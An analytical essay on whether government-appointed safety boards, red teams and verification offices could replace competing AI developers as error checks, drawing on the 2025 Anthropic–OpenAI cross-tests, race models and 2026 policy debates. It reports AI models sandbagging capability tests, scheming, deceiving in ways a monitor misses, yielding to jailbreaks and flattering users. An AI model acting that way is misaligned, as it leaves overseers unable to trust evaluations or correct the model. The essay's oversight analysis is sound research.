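# Whether appointed oversight bodies can substitute for competing AI developers as error checks

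## What checks would a single government AI program lose, and what would replace them?

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, compete to build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the most capable yet built. Some writers and some advisers to Congress want the United States government to take over this work or organize it as a national effort. Taken furthest, this would produce a consolidated program, a single government-led effort that has absorbed or displaced the separate developers. No such program exists as of December 2026.

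Suppose a single government program trained the strongest AI model in the country. Before using the model for the program's own research, the staff test it for dangerous skills. The model detects the test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The staff believe the low scores and give the model wider access to their computers. Nobody inside the program has caught the mistake, so someone outside has to. Today an engineer at a competing company might run into the same behavior in that company's model and publish the finding. After consolidation, that engineer would work for the same employer as the people who made the mistake, or would have left the field. The program's designers could appoint people to look for errors in the competitors' place, but it is unclear whether those people would find what competitors find.

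### Who wants a single program

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains an often-cited proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive domain. The proposal heads a set of recommendations that the twelve commissioners approved unanimously. It calls for multiyear contracts and funding for the leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and for a defense supply rating that would give the project national priority. It does not mention merging the companies, so a government could follow it in full and still have five labs competing for its contracts.

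Calls for public ownership grew louder in 2026, and they differ in how many developers would remain. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would turn those two companies into government agencies if investors abandon them. Congress would oversee model development, organized like a national laboratory, and the data centers would operate like a water or power utility. Schneier and Sanders count an end to "perpetually dueling training runs" among the benefits, because duplicate runs waste money and energy. But duplicate runs also let labs check their results against each other's, a benefit they do not consider. They acknowledge that other private labs might survive. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Three days later, in *No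 Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) added that he had never meant for the owners to be rescued.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies, which is certainly true when discussing error checks. A government that bought half of every AI company would change who owns them but not the number of developers. It might also eliminate rival developers without buying anything. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to national defense. An administration that directed enough computing power to its own project could stop everyone else from training frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that people dispute whether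 this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

The opponents are at least as varied. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects every form of public ownership, including Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50 percent stake in the large AI companies. He argues that people discover which ideas work through competition among firms, and he predicts that regulated monopoly would eventually replace that competition. His argument is mostly about innovation, but it also applies to errors, because the same process reveals which ideas fail. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, would rather the state be a referee than the main player. Former White House AI czar David Sacks also warned against nationalization, according to Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for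 government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp of the software company Palantir told fellow executives that same week that the nationalizers had the momentum.

Other objections come from people who worry more about the dangers of AI than about markets. The research organization Forethought has argued against centralizing. AI Futures' *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen and colleagues, recommends nearly the opposite of a consolidated program, with all AI research made public and dozens of companies around the world catching up to the frontier while humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticizes the nuclear comparison itself but finds it useful on one point, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. Her examples are the president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of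 today's AI companies. A merger would not obviously reduce that danger, since it would leave fewer people able to decide differently.

The federal government has so far taken a much lighter approach. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026) describes a voluntary accord under which AI companies would in effect police themselves, followed by a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group first met officially on October 15, 2026, and did not discuss new laws or rules. It has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) describes the task as recommending Washington's role, reportedly including how the government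 learns of AI incidents and how it should respond.

### Four steps from a mistake to a correction

An error check is any process in which someone finds another party's mistake and gets it corrected. This takes four steps, and if any of them fails, the mistake stays in place.

1. **Having access.** The checker needs to get at whatever could reveal the error. A program knows things about its work that its overseer does not, a condition economists call information asymmetry. In the sandbagging example, an overseer who receives only the test scores has accurate numbers and no way to learn that they mislead. The overseer would need the model itself, or records of what it did during the tests.
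2. **Noticing the error.** People can look straight at the evidence and miss what it means, particularly if they share the assumptions of those who made the mistake. A correlated error is a mistake that two checkers make together more often than chance would predict. If each of two independent checkers misses a certain flaw one time in ten, both will miss it about one time in a hundred. If the second checker misses whatever the first one misses, the figure stays at one in ten, and the second checker adds nothing.
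3. **Saying so.** Somebody who has noticed a flaw may keep quiet out of loyalty, because the work is secret, or to protect a career. Several US agencies have formal channels for dissent, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that fear of retaliation has often kept employees from using them.
4. **Getting it corrected.** Someone with power over the work has to change it or stop it. A veto is the formal power to stop a step, as opposed to the power to advise against it. Correction can also come without any formal power, as when customers leave.

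The officials who run the Super Intelligence Force already treat the last two as separate duties. In the warning to AI companies that Stan quotes, they object separately to "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". A company can report a problem promptly and still do very little about it.

### What rivals supply, and what an authority could appoint

A rival developer is a separate organization that builds comparable models and gains when a competitor's errors become public. Rivals use different methods, criticize each other publicly and put competitive pressure on each other.

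Using different methods mainly helps developers notice errors. In a small example of such differences, AI companies' published safety policies commit each company to retest its models for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) has grown by a set factor. When Hastings-Woodhouse compared the policies in 2025, the factor was two for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and six for Google DeepMind. If a dangerous ability can appear between tests when compute grows sixfold, a company that tests at every doubling has a better chance of seeing it first. A consolidated program would have one schedule. Hastings-Woodhouse sees an advantage in common rules, at least for the thresholds that trigger a pause, because no careless competitor could then gain by ignoring them. That advantage is real, but if the common number is wrong, no other developer will be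 using a different one that might reveal the mistake.

A competitor's staff can publicly criticize a developer without its permission, and they may profit from doing so. Sometimes critics found their own company. Schneier and Sanders recall that the founders of OpenAI, and later those of Anthropic, were AI developers who feared where existing companies would steer the technology. They also think both companies later gave in to the same market incentives. Still, the founders were able to leave and build a model in their own way. In a country with only one program, a dissenting researcher who left would have no other frontier model to work on.

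Competition gives a company reason to fix flaws that no regulator has ordered it to fix, because customers, investors and staff can leave for a rival. It also allows yardstick comparison, which means judging one organization by the results of others that face the same task. An official who sees one company's model fail a test that two others pass can ask the company why, without needing deep knowledge of how any of the models work. With a single government program, the official could compare its model only with its predecessors and with whatever foreign developers reveal. Schneier and Sanders remark that the best models largely perform and behave alike, which makes it easy for customers to switch but also raises the question of how often the models share the same faults.

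Rivals are weakest as a check when it comes to access. They can study a competitor's publications and its products once they are on sale, but rarely anything more. Hastings-Woodhouse stresses that catastrophic risks could arise before release, during training or while a developer uses a model internally. In the sandbagging example, a competitor's engineers would not have had access to the model. At best, they could have discovered the same behavior in another model and warned everyone.

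An appointed oversight body is a group named by an authority to check a program that it does not run, and the authority can give it the access that rivals lack. The bodies come in three forms:

- A safety board is an appointed panel that reviews evidence of safety and advises on, or decides, whether work may proceed.
- A red team is a group assigned to attack a system, plan or conclusion in order to find its faults.
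- A verification office runs its own tests of a program's claims instead of reviewing the program's tests.

Oversight bodies differ in how much they depend on evidence prepared by the program. Board members who read a file of sandbagged scores may well approve the model. A verification office might repeat the same tests and get the same low scores, unless its staff think of a different test. A red team starts by suspecting that the scores are wrong, so it is the most likely to try something else, but it usually has no power to stop anything. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff, could serve in any of these roles.

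### Hastings-Woodhouse's design

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and drew up seven "safety features" for a US project under direct government control. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development. The features are meant to limit the damage if it does.

The proposal centers on a civilian-led board of technical experts with binding authority from an act of Congress. The board would decide whether the project could train a large model at a new level of computing power, and whether it could use a finished model internally for specified kinds of research. Board members would have the same access to data centers, information and personnel as on-site contractors. Appointments would follow the model of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, though the Department of Energy may refuse that board's recommendations. As far as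 possible, the AI board would oversee only technical safety and leave strategic uses of AI to others, partly to avoid concentrating power in the board itself.

The technical teams would have to come before the board at fixed checkpoints:

- before pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data
- after pre-training and before post-training, when developers refine the model's behavior
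- before the project's own staff start to use the model
- before the model gets access to additional systems, data or computing resources

At each checkpoint, the teams present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If they cannot make the case, the work stops, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with nuclear regulation, in which a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The AI board would set comparable limits for the project's models.

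The board needs a supermajority to go ahead or to resume training after a pause. A simple majority is enough for reversible matters such as a new evaluation technique. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the size of the board or of the supermajority. If the board had five members and a two-thirds rule, four would have to vote yes, so it would take at least two to hold a model back.

On paper, this gives the board more access than any rival has and more power to correct errors. But the board may still struggle to notice them, because the people who built the model also write the safety case, and the board has to find its flaws. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of 2025, and she accepts that the project would probably have to pause as a result. She also expects pressure to continue. If tests are inconclusive,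 the project's leaders may tolerate some risk of catastrophe for fear that a foreign adversary will overtake them. Merging American companies would not end that foreign competition.

Finding qualified board members may be hard too. By the time the board forms, she writes, the project may have drafted many or even most of the companies' employees. She looks instead to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and to independent research groups such as METR, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both commissioned to evaluate their models. Such evaluators can now learn from more than one developer's work, but in a consolidated program they would have only one developer to learn from.

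Two bodies below the board would monitor the project day to day. An internal audit team would check that staff follow the safety rules and look for weaknesses in the rules themselves. Existing federal auditors probably lack the technical skill for this, so she suggests a special inspector general for the project. The audit team's work is modeled on that of an Anthropic group that runs experiments to try to show how the company's own safety techniques and tests could fail, so the team is the closest thing in the design to a red team.

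Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate risk monitoring team whose only job would be to estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint. She wants to keep the people who measure the risk apart from the people who manage it, a stricter separation than the National Research Council recommended for federal agencies in 1983. The council feared that the two groups would stop talking to each other; she would have them meet regularly, for example every week. She would also let the monitoring team use the project's own AI models to make forecasts, if the board approves. The board would need to be careful about this, because a model that shares a flaw with the one under review could lead the monitors into the same mistake as the builders.

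Information would reach all these bodies by several routes. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed an ability on a predetermined list. Any technical employee who suspected extreme and imminent danger could have a training run halted through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model so that it could not manipulate them. The employee would then justify the halt to the audit and monitoring teams, perhaps within the hour, and a credible concern would go on to the board and a senior official. The president could also order a halt.

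Slower disagreements go through a dissent channel modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, must resolve the complaint. The dissenter can stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case, and can appeal the decision. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes stronger whistleblower protection, because whether current law covers people who use such channels is untested. These provisions make it much safer to speak up, but they don't give anyone a competitor's motive to do so, and she expects the project's incentives to favor whoever gives the less cautious assessment.

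Hastings-Woodhouse would give every line of safety research its own team, because nobody knows which will succeed. This might recover some variety of method inside the project, but it is not internal rivalry, meaning competition between separate teams or laboratories inside one government program. Her teams work on different problems, meet regularly to discuss results and may merge, and none of them builds a second frontier model to compare with the first.

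Her design also includes an intelligence division that follows adversaries' progress and plans for crises. It is separate from the builders so that it has no reason to exaggerate. Her plan for automated research limits how much authority AI systems may have and how much they may speed up the work, since a thirtyfold speedup could require thirty or more times as many hours of human review.

The "designated verification project" is the feature most easily misread. It would develop methods, such as controls built into computer chips, for confirming that countries comply with treaties restricting powerful AI, and it could sit in a Department of Energy laboratory outside the core project. Its staff would check other states' compliance and help those states check America's, but they would not test the core project's claims about its own models. Some of that testing might fall to the audit team,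 but the design has no verification office in the sense defined above, so a government that adopted all seven features would still have to create one.

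## What do rival developers catch, and what does their rivalry make worse?

The more of each other's errors rival developers catch today, the more an appointed oversight body would have to replace. There is little evidence on how many they catch, and much of it comes from the summer of 2025, when two of the largest competitors tested each other's models and researchers at both companies publicly criticized a third developer.

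### The 2025 cross-tests

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six were already on the market. OpenAI's staff used a public interface to access the Claude models, and both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

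| Area | What OpenAI did | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Hid a password in the model's instructions and tried to extract it; in other conversations, coaxed the model to disobey its instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly on the password; the Claude models did slightly better than o3 in the conversations |
| Jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) | Asked 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | The Claude models were weakest when a harmful question was put in the past tense, a trick that o3 resisted better |
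| Made-up facts | Asked about real people and trivia, with no web access | The Claude models refused to answer as much as 70 percent of the time; o3 answered far more often and made up more |
| Scheming (misleading the people in charge) | Ran 13 scenarios, designed with the evaluator Apollo Research, 100 times each | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; Opus 4 with written reasoning and o4-mini did worse |

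Some of these scores are hard to compare. OpenAI's testers found the prompts for the disobedience test by attacking OpenAI's own models, so it is not very surprising that Claude resisted them. They also developed nearly all the scheming scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, but the two companies' models scored about the same in those scenarios.

A test in which the model plays a math tutor who mustn't give away the answer produced a more useful result. Two of the best performers, o3 and Sonnet 4, each resisted prompts that the other was more likely to give in to. o3 gave in more often when a user invoked a program director or a blind student, and Sonnet did so when a user claimed halfway through that the rules had changed. Either company could have found its own model's weakness alone, but a yardstick comparison with the other model showed that the weakness was avoidable.

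The exercise also showed that OpenAI's automatic grader sometimes marked a tactful redirection as a failure because it wasn't a blunt refusal. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude. OpenAI's researchers read many of the answers themselves and concluded that grading errors accounted for most of the apparent gap on jailbreaks between Claude and OpenAI's own reasoning models. If they had graded only their own models, they would have had fewer such errors to notice.

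In one scenario, similar to the sandbagging example, the testers led o3 to believe that it would lose knowledge if it scored too well, and o3 wrote in its reasoning that it would get some questions wrong on purpose. OpenAI caught this in its own model, so a developer doesn't always need a rival to find sandbagging. But o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often deceived without using the language of deception. A monitor that looked for open admissions would work well on o3 but miss much of what Opus 4 did. Staff who had only worked with o3 might not discover this weakness until a later model reasoned more like Opus 4.

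Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models had mixed results. A summary, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, reports that o3 behaved better than Opus 4 on most measures, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini behaved worse than comparable Claude models, especially in helping with harmful requests. No model showed severe misalignment. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* adds a finding that embarrassed both companies: Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tended to agree with users who seemed delusional, particularly in long conversations. According to VentureBeat, both companies also found that reasoning models resist jailbreaks better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1.

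It is less clear how much the companies learned about their own models. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, though it singled out a few categories it had not emphasized, such as bizarre behavior, whistleblowing and talk of spirituality. It also described improvements in its newer model, GPT-5, but it had launched that model before the results came out, so those improvements are poor evidence that the cross-test led to fixes. Customers and regulators probably learned more than the developers, because they could now see how one company's product performed on a competitor's tests.

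Developers can also learn from rivals' models without a formal exchange. Researchers in a fellowship program run by Anthropic worked with colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, to generate more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on these scenarios. Where the models disagreed, the researchers looked for contradictions and ambiguities in a model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave. A consolidated program could still use some of this method, because even models from the same company often disagreed, but it would have fewer models to compare, all trained by one organization.

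### Why nobody has repeated them

The two companies came close to a second round in 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that story, the agreement would have been legally binding and given each company access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones. Each would have promised to keep no data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that the talks got as far as contracts before the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

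Ehsan suggests several obstacles to cross-testing. A tester learns where a competitor's model breaks, which is commercially valuable. The tester could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. And a rival's written warning becomes evidence against a company that releases the model anyway. Elon Musk counts this as an advantage because the threat of liability would make the warning hard to ignore, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason not to sign a testing agreement. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing probably can't stay voluntary, since whoever joins first takes on risks that the others avoid.

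The 2025 tests depended on the companies' consent too. SQ Magazine reports that Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over its terms of service and made an exception for safety testing. The cross-tests are therefore a slightly odd example of competition, because the companies had different methods as competitors but had to stop competing for a while to use them on each other. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called for more cross-testing, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

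Musk, who runs a competing AI company, would go much further. In *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in July 2026 Musk proposed that the leading companies talk every few weeks about safety and review each other's models before release, with government as a last resort. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) that by September he wanted to include Meta, Google and the leading Chinese developers. Companies would hand over models and testing tools in advance, and rivals would warn of any problems they found. Reviewing models before release would remove a major weakness of the 2025 exercise. It would also give commercial secrets to the people best placed to exploit them. Ehsan warns of the opposite danger, that two dominant companies could keep smaller ones out by certifying each other, without making anyone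 safer.

### Researchers at rival companies criticize xAI

Researchers at rival companies can publicly criticize a developer without its consent. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, a document describing a model's risks and the tests its developer ran. The day before, xAI's chatbot had been posting antisemitic messages on the social network X. Maxwell Zeff's TechCrunch article *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI* (2025) collected the reactions. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor then working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said the lack of a system card was reckless and broke with what other major developers did. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but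 xAI had not published the results.

On August 20, about six weeks after the release, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and a revised policy on managing risk. The critics may have helped bring about this change in documentation, but xAI was also facing a scandal over the antisemitic posts and plenty of attention from journalists. Barak and Marks could see, as anyone could, that a report was missing, but they had no way to know whether the tests behind it were any good.

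The case also complicates the idea that rivals speak up because they gain from it. Barak wrote that he had been reluctant to comment on Grok's safety because he worked for a competitor. Readers discount what competitors say about each other, often with good reason, and the critics' own industry had its own lapses. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card at all. Still, both men kept their jobs. An employee of a consolidated program who said the same about its only model would be criticizing his own employer, perhaps about classified work.

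### Do buyers and developers reward safety?

Developers copy each other's safety practices. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, OpenAI published its version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Competition explains only part of this, because governments were also asking for such policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them.

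Rivalry can also weaken standards. When OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions for doing so include announcing the change publicly and not meaningfully raising the overall risk. Even so, a single competitor with weaker safeguards could give OpenAI a reason to relax its own.

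The evidence about buyers is worse. On July 14, 2025, less than a week after the antisemitic posts, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department had presumably chosen the companies earlier, but it didn't visibly hold the episode against xAI.

Users sometimes prefer a model's flaws. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people excessively. The company's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI followed the users' preference. Public complaints forced the company to begin withdrawing the update within days, which counts in favor of the market. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August, so many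 customers objected that it brought the older model back for subscribers.

Ehsan expects banks, hospitals and governments to pay for models that someone outside the developer has checked, once a regulator requires such checks. If that is right, developers would compete on safety, but most of the demand for it would come from regulation.

### What rivals cannot see

The cross-tests and the 2026 draft agreement covered only released models, but much of the danger may arise before release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI found that its upcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, introduced new safety practices and paused some of its work on models. No competitor could have found those risks by buying access, because Astra had not been released.

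A company can also apply weaker rules to the models it uses internally. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written papers with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, as warning that developers have often run models internally without deploying safeguards. A customer who tests the finished product would see the safeguards working and conclude that nothing was wrong. Outside evaluators have sometimes had better access than customers do.

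Developers also decide what to tell the public, and they have commercial reasons to leave things out. A company that discovers a new way for models to fail can warn its competitors, or it can quietly fix its own model and keep the advantage. Quiet fixes leave no trace, so nobody can say how often companies make them.

### Forethought's case for several projects

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024, updated 2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is the fullest attempt to weigh these effects against the dangers of racing. They accept that competition gives developers a reason to hurry and neglect safety, but say it also gives them reasons to scrutinize each other's systems, to publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and to build safer products. They call this a race to the top. They add that the incentive to build safer products works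 only "to the extent that consumers desire this and can tell the difference". The reception of GPT-4o suggests that both conditions can fail.

Hadshar and Davidson argue that if the projects merge, fewer people outside the program will have the technical skill to recognize malpractice, and fewer will have a reason to expose it. An authority could hire people with the skill, but the motive is harder to replace. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project could probably install secret loyalties, meaning that it covertly trains an AI system to serve a particular person or group, with less risk of discovery. The argument could be stronger for misconduct than for errors in general, because ordinary mistakes may be easier to find than deliberate concealment.

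They also doubt that a merger would end racing. Teams inside the project might race each other, and China might speed up its own work in response. If officials had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a bigger lead. Regulation could also temper a race among several American companies without merging them.

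Forethought thinks it "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad, but guesses that it would probably be bad. Its main reason is that centralizing would concentrate power, and the loss of scrutiny is one mechanism among several. It also worries that whoever runs the project could revoke the checks built into it. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many others do, and says that someone more worried about misalignment might reasonably reach a different conclusion. It offers no data on how often rivals expose malpractice. The cases above give some support to its claim that they do, mainly for faults visible from outside.

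### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) sets out the opposing case in a mathematical model where several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the safety level the team chose, and an unsafe AI causes a disaster for everyone.

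A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, and enmity is 1. The leader might prefer a safety level of 0.5, for a score of 0.4. But the other team could then win by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, and it would rather have a 30 percent chance of a safe victory than let the leader succeed. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.2, so that the other team couldn't overtake it even with no precautions. The leader then wins, but with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

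In general, the leader's safety level is the gap between the top two teams divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity in the example were 0.5, the leader could keep its safety level at 0.4, and the risk would fall to 60 percent. The team behind would then expect the same payoff, 0.2, from letting the leader win (half of 0.4) as from cutting its own safety to 0.2 and winning.

More teams usually make things worse, because the leader is then likely to have someone closer behind. The table gives the average chance of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum:

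| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability, including their own | Teams know everybody's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

In the model, a team with no rivals takes every precaution, so its risk is zero. Most of the danger appears when a second team joins, and later teams add less. Merging four American companies into a consolidated program would still leave a foreign competitor. That change from five teams to two would lower the risk from 83 to 67 percent if everyone's capability is known, and only a further merger with the foreign competitor would bring it to zero.

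The columns differ because teams in this model that don't know where they stand can't calculate how much safety they must give up, so knowledge increases the danger. That seems to be an argument against openness, but the relevant knowledge is how capable a rival is, whereas the cross-tests mostly examined how a rival's models misbehave. In practice it may be difficult to reveal one without the other.

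Adding a team doesn't always raise the risk. If enmity is below about one seventh and each team knows only its own capability, the equations give a slightly lower average risk with three teams than with two. With enmity that low, no team is very desperate to win, and a third entrant raises the chance that the winner is skilled enough to take precautions and still win.

The model assumes that teams never make mistakes. Every disaster in it comes from precautions that a team knowingly skipped, and a lone team is perfectly safe because it wants to be. The staff in the sandbagging example also wanted to be safe, but they believed a false test score. The model can therefore estimate the harm that rivalry causes, but not any good that rivals do by finding errors.

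A rough adjustment gives an idea of how much good they would have to do. Suppose a lone team that took every precaution it could think of would still face a 30 percent chance of disaster from dangers it overlooked. That is well below the 50 percent risk that two hostile teams create in the table's best case. But if enmity were 0.5, the same two teams would have zero risk when neither knew anyone's capability, and the lone team would be more dangerous. The answer depends heavily on how much developers hate to lose to each other, which nobody has measured.

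### More projects, more chances of disaster

A simpler reply to Forethought is that each extra project adds another chance of catastrophe. If five projects each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing one, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. A single project with a 20 percent chance would be four times as dangerous as any of the five, but still slightly safer than all five together.

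Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply similar reasoning to people who mean well. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and five developers could each build and release one like it. If each independently has a 90 percent chance of judging the danger correctly, the chance that at least one wrongly releases it is about 41 percent. Rival developers also check one another's work, and additional developers help with that because a flaw survives only if all of them miss it. But since each can also act alone, every additional developer raises the chance that one of them makes a mistake that leads to harm.

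A single project with a board could reverse this by requiring several people to agree before it does anything risky, as Hastings-Woodhouse's supermajority rule does. Merging projects might also make models harder to steal. Forethought grants that one project would have fewer security systems that could fail, though it would attract more serious attacks.

These calculations treat the projects' risks as fixed and independent, but the risks may be neither. If developers make the same mistakes, five projects are less dangerous than the formula implies, but also less useful as checks on one another. Developers can also learn from a small accident at one of the other projects. The comparison is only fair if the merged project is no more ambitious than the companies it replaced, and with their combined computing power it could reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

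### The calls to slow down in 2026

The race model predicts that teams will give up safety they would rather keep. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had long presented itself as the cautious developer, dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. A company looking for an excuse would make the same argument, but it is close to the logic of the model, in which a leader that takes more precautions than the race allows loses to another team.

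In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*). He wanted voluntary slowdowns and shared safety thresholds that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

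Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging restraint on the most advanced systems. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly embraced it. According to 凤凰网, Musk later clarified that he agreed about the danger but did not accept Amodei's whole plan. The same article describes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned in protest at the speed of the work.

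The people who wrote and signed these appeals know the industry from inside and were describing a pressure on their own companies, so they are good witnesses that the pressure exists. They are less reliable on the remedy, because leading companies have an interest in an agreement that stops others from catching up. Four consumers made roughly that accusation in court. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's company, of illegally agreeing to slow AI. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need a waiver from antitrust law, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

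Antitrust law, which keeps developers competing, can also discourage them from cooperating on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought developers didn't need an antitrust waiver to cooperate on safety, and said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information on loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Claims Journal judged that Congress was unlikely to pass anything before the end of the year, and President Trump called the fears about AI "a hoax". The three companies have since gone ahead by themselves, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes their plans for a standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027.

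Competing developers can still show restraint. OpenAI paused some of its model work that August, only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it had no need to slow down. OpenAI accepted a possible delay even though both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In the race model, a team with a narrow lead could not have risked even a partial pause. Most of the people asking for a slowdown wanted common limits on separate companies, not a merger. Such limits would reduce the pressure to hurry and keep the competitors who might notice a mistake.

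### Which errors rivalry finds and which it causes

Rivals are good at finding faults that show up in a product anyone can use, especially when their own product does better. They also notice when a competitor fails to publish something that everyone else publishes. They have been much worse at finding faults that customers like, such as flattery, and they have almost no chance of finding faults in a model that a company uses only internally.

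The errors that rivalry causes are mostly decisions about time and money. A company cuts a round of tests short, runs a model internally before its safeguards are ready, or gives up a promise to stop. These decisions happen inside the company, often before release, where competitors are least able to see them. Competitors are therefore likely to miss these errors, and an overseer with inside access would be better placed to find them.

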